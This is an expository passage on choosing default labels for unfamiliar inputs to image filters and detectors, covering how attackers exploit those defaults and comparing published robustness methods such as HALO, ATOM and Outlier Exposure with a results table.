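A predictable default can help an attacker. Suppose a filter labels uploaded pictures "allowed" or "blocked" and defaults to "allowed" for unfamiliar inputs. Someone who wants a harmful picture to pass may only need to make it unlike the training data, which doesn't require knowing the network's weights.

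This changes the expected loss from each default, because the share of harmful inputs is no longer fixed. Suppose allowing a harmful picture has a loss of 50 and blocking a harmless one has a loss of 1. If 1% of unfamiliar pictures are harmful, the expected loss per picture is 0.50 for "allowed" and 0.99 for "blocked", so "allowed" is the better default. "Blocked" becomes better once the harmful share exceeds $1/51$, or about 2%, and attackers who discover the default could easily raise the share above that.

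A cautious default can be abused too. If unfamiliar pictures go to human reviewers, somebody could send thousands of them to create a backlog. On a production line with "faulty" as the default, anyone who can fog the lens could stop the line. The designer has to ask who gains from each label, and may need to limit how many unfamiliar inputs one source can send.

Attackers with more knowledge can also move an unfamiliar input away from its default by optimising small changes against the network. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits this way and moved the network's outputs away from the constant solution. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) lists four types of input that a robust detector must handle: familiar and unfamiliar inputs, each with and without an attack.

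*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) tested all four with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a separate set of outlier photographs. The attack used the network's own gradients and changed no pixel by more than 8/255, about 3% of the full range. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a detector ranked a random CIFAR-100 picture as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 picture. ATOM has an extra class and trains on attacked outliers. HALO trains against attacks on both familiar pictures and outliers.

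| Attack | Outlier Exposure | ATOM | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 91.4 | 83.4 |
| Makes familiar pictures look unfamiliar | 0.4 | 3.3 | 66.9 |
| Makes unfamiliar pictures look familiar | 0.2 | 49.8 | 67.5 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.1 | 48.9 |

Chance is 50%, so the attacks almost completely reversed the ranking for Outlier Exposure. ATOM's extra class protected unfamiliar pictures somewhat but hardly protected familiar ones. An attacker could therefore push ordinary pictures towards the extra class, which would matter if assigning a picture to that class stopped a machine or called in a reviewer. HALO was much harder to fool, but it performed worse than the other two methods when there was no attack.

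Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured rankings rather than which class the classifier assigned to outliers. HALO also trains the classifier towards equal class probabilities on outliers, so a designer who wants both robustness and a chosen default class would have to combine HALO's style of training with a specific target class and test the result.

*RODEO* (2025) reports that outliers close to the training data are far more helpful than distant ones for training a detector to withstand attacks. Close outliers also overlap more with familiar pictures, so the false alarm rate needs checking again after training.

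Using one attack for both training and testing can make a defence look stronger than it is. *ROAST* (2026) checked for this in anomaly detectors for patient data. It uses a simulated attack to identify the patients whose records are most vulnerable, then selects training data on that basis. The detectors caught about 73% of attacked anomalies when the same attack was used for selection and testing, and about 71% when the attacks differed, so most of the protection carried over. Under one of the four attacks, projected gradient descent, the average was 62%, below the 65% for detectors trained on all patients. Although *ROAST* did not test image classifiers, its measure, recall, is a better model for testing a target class than a ranking score because it counts actual decisions. The corresponding figures for each attack are the share of attacked unfamiliar inputs that are still assigned to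 the target class and the share of attacked familiar inputs that are wrongly assigned to it.
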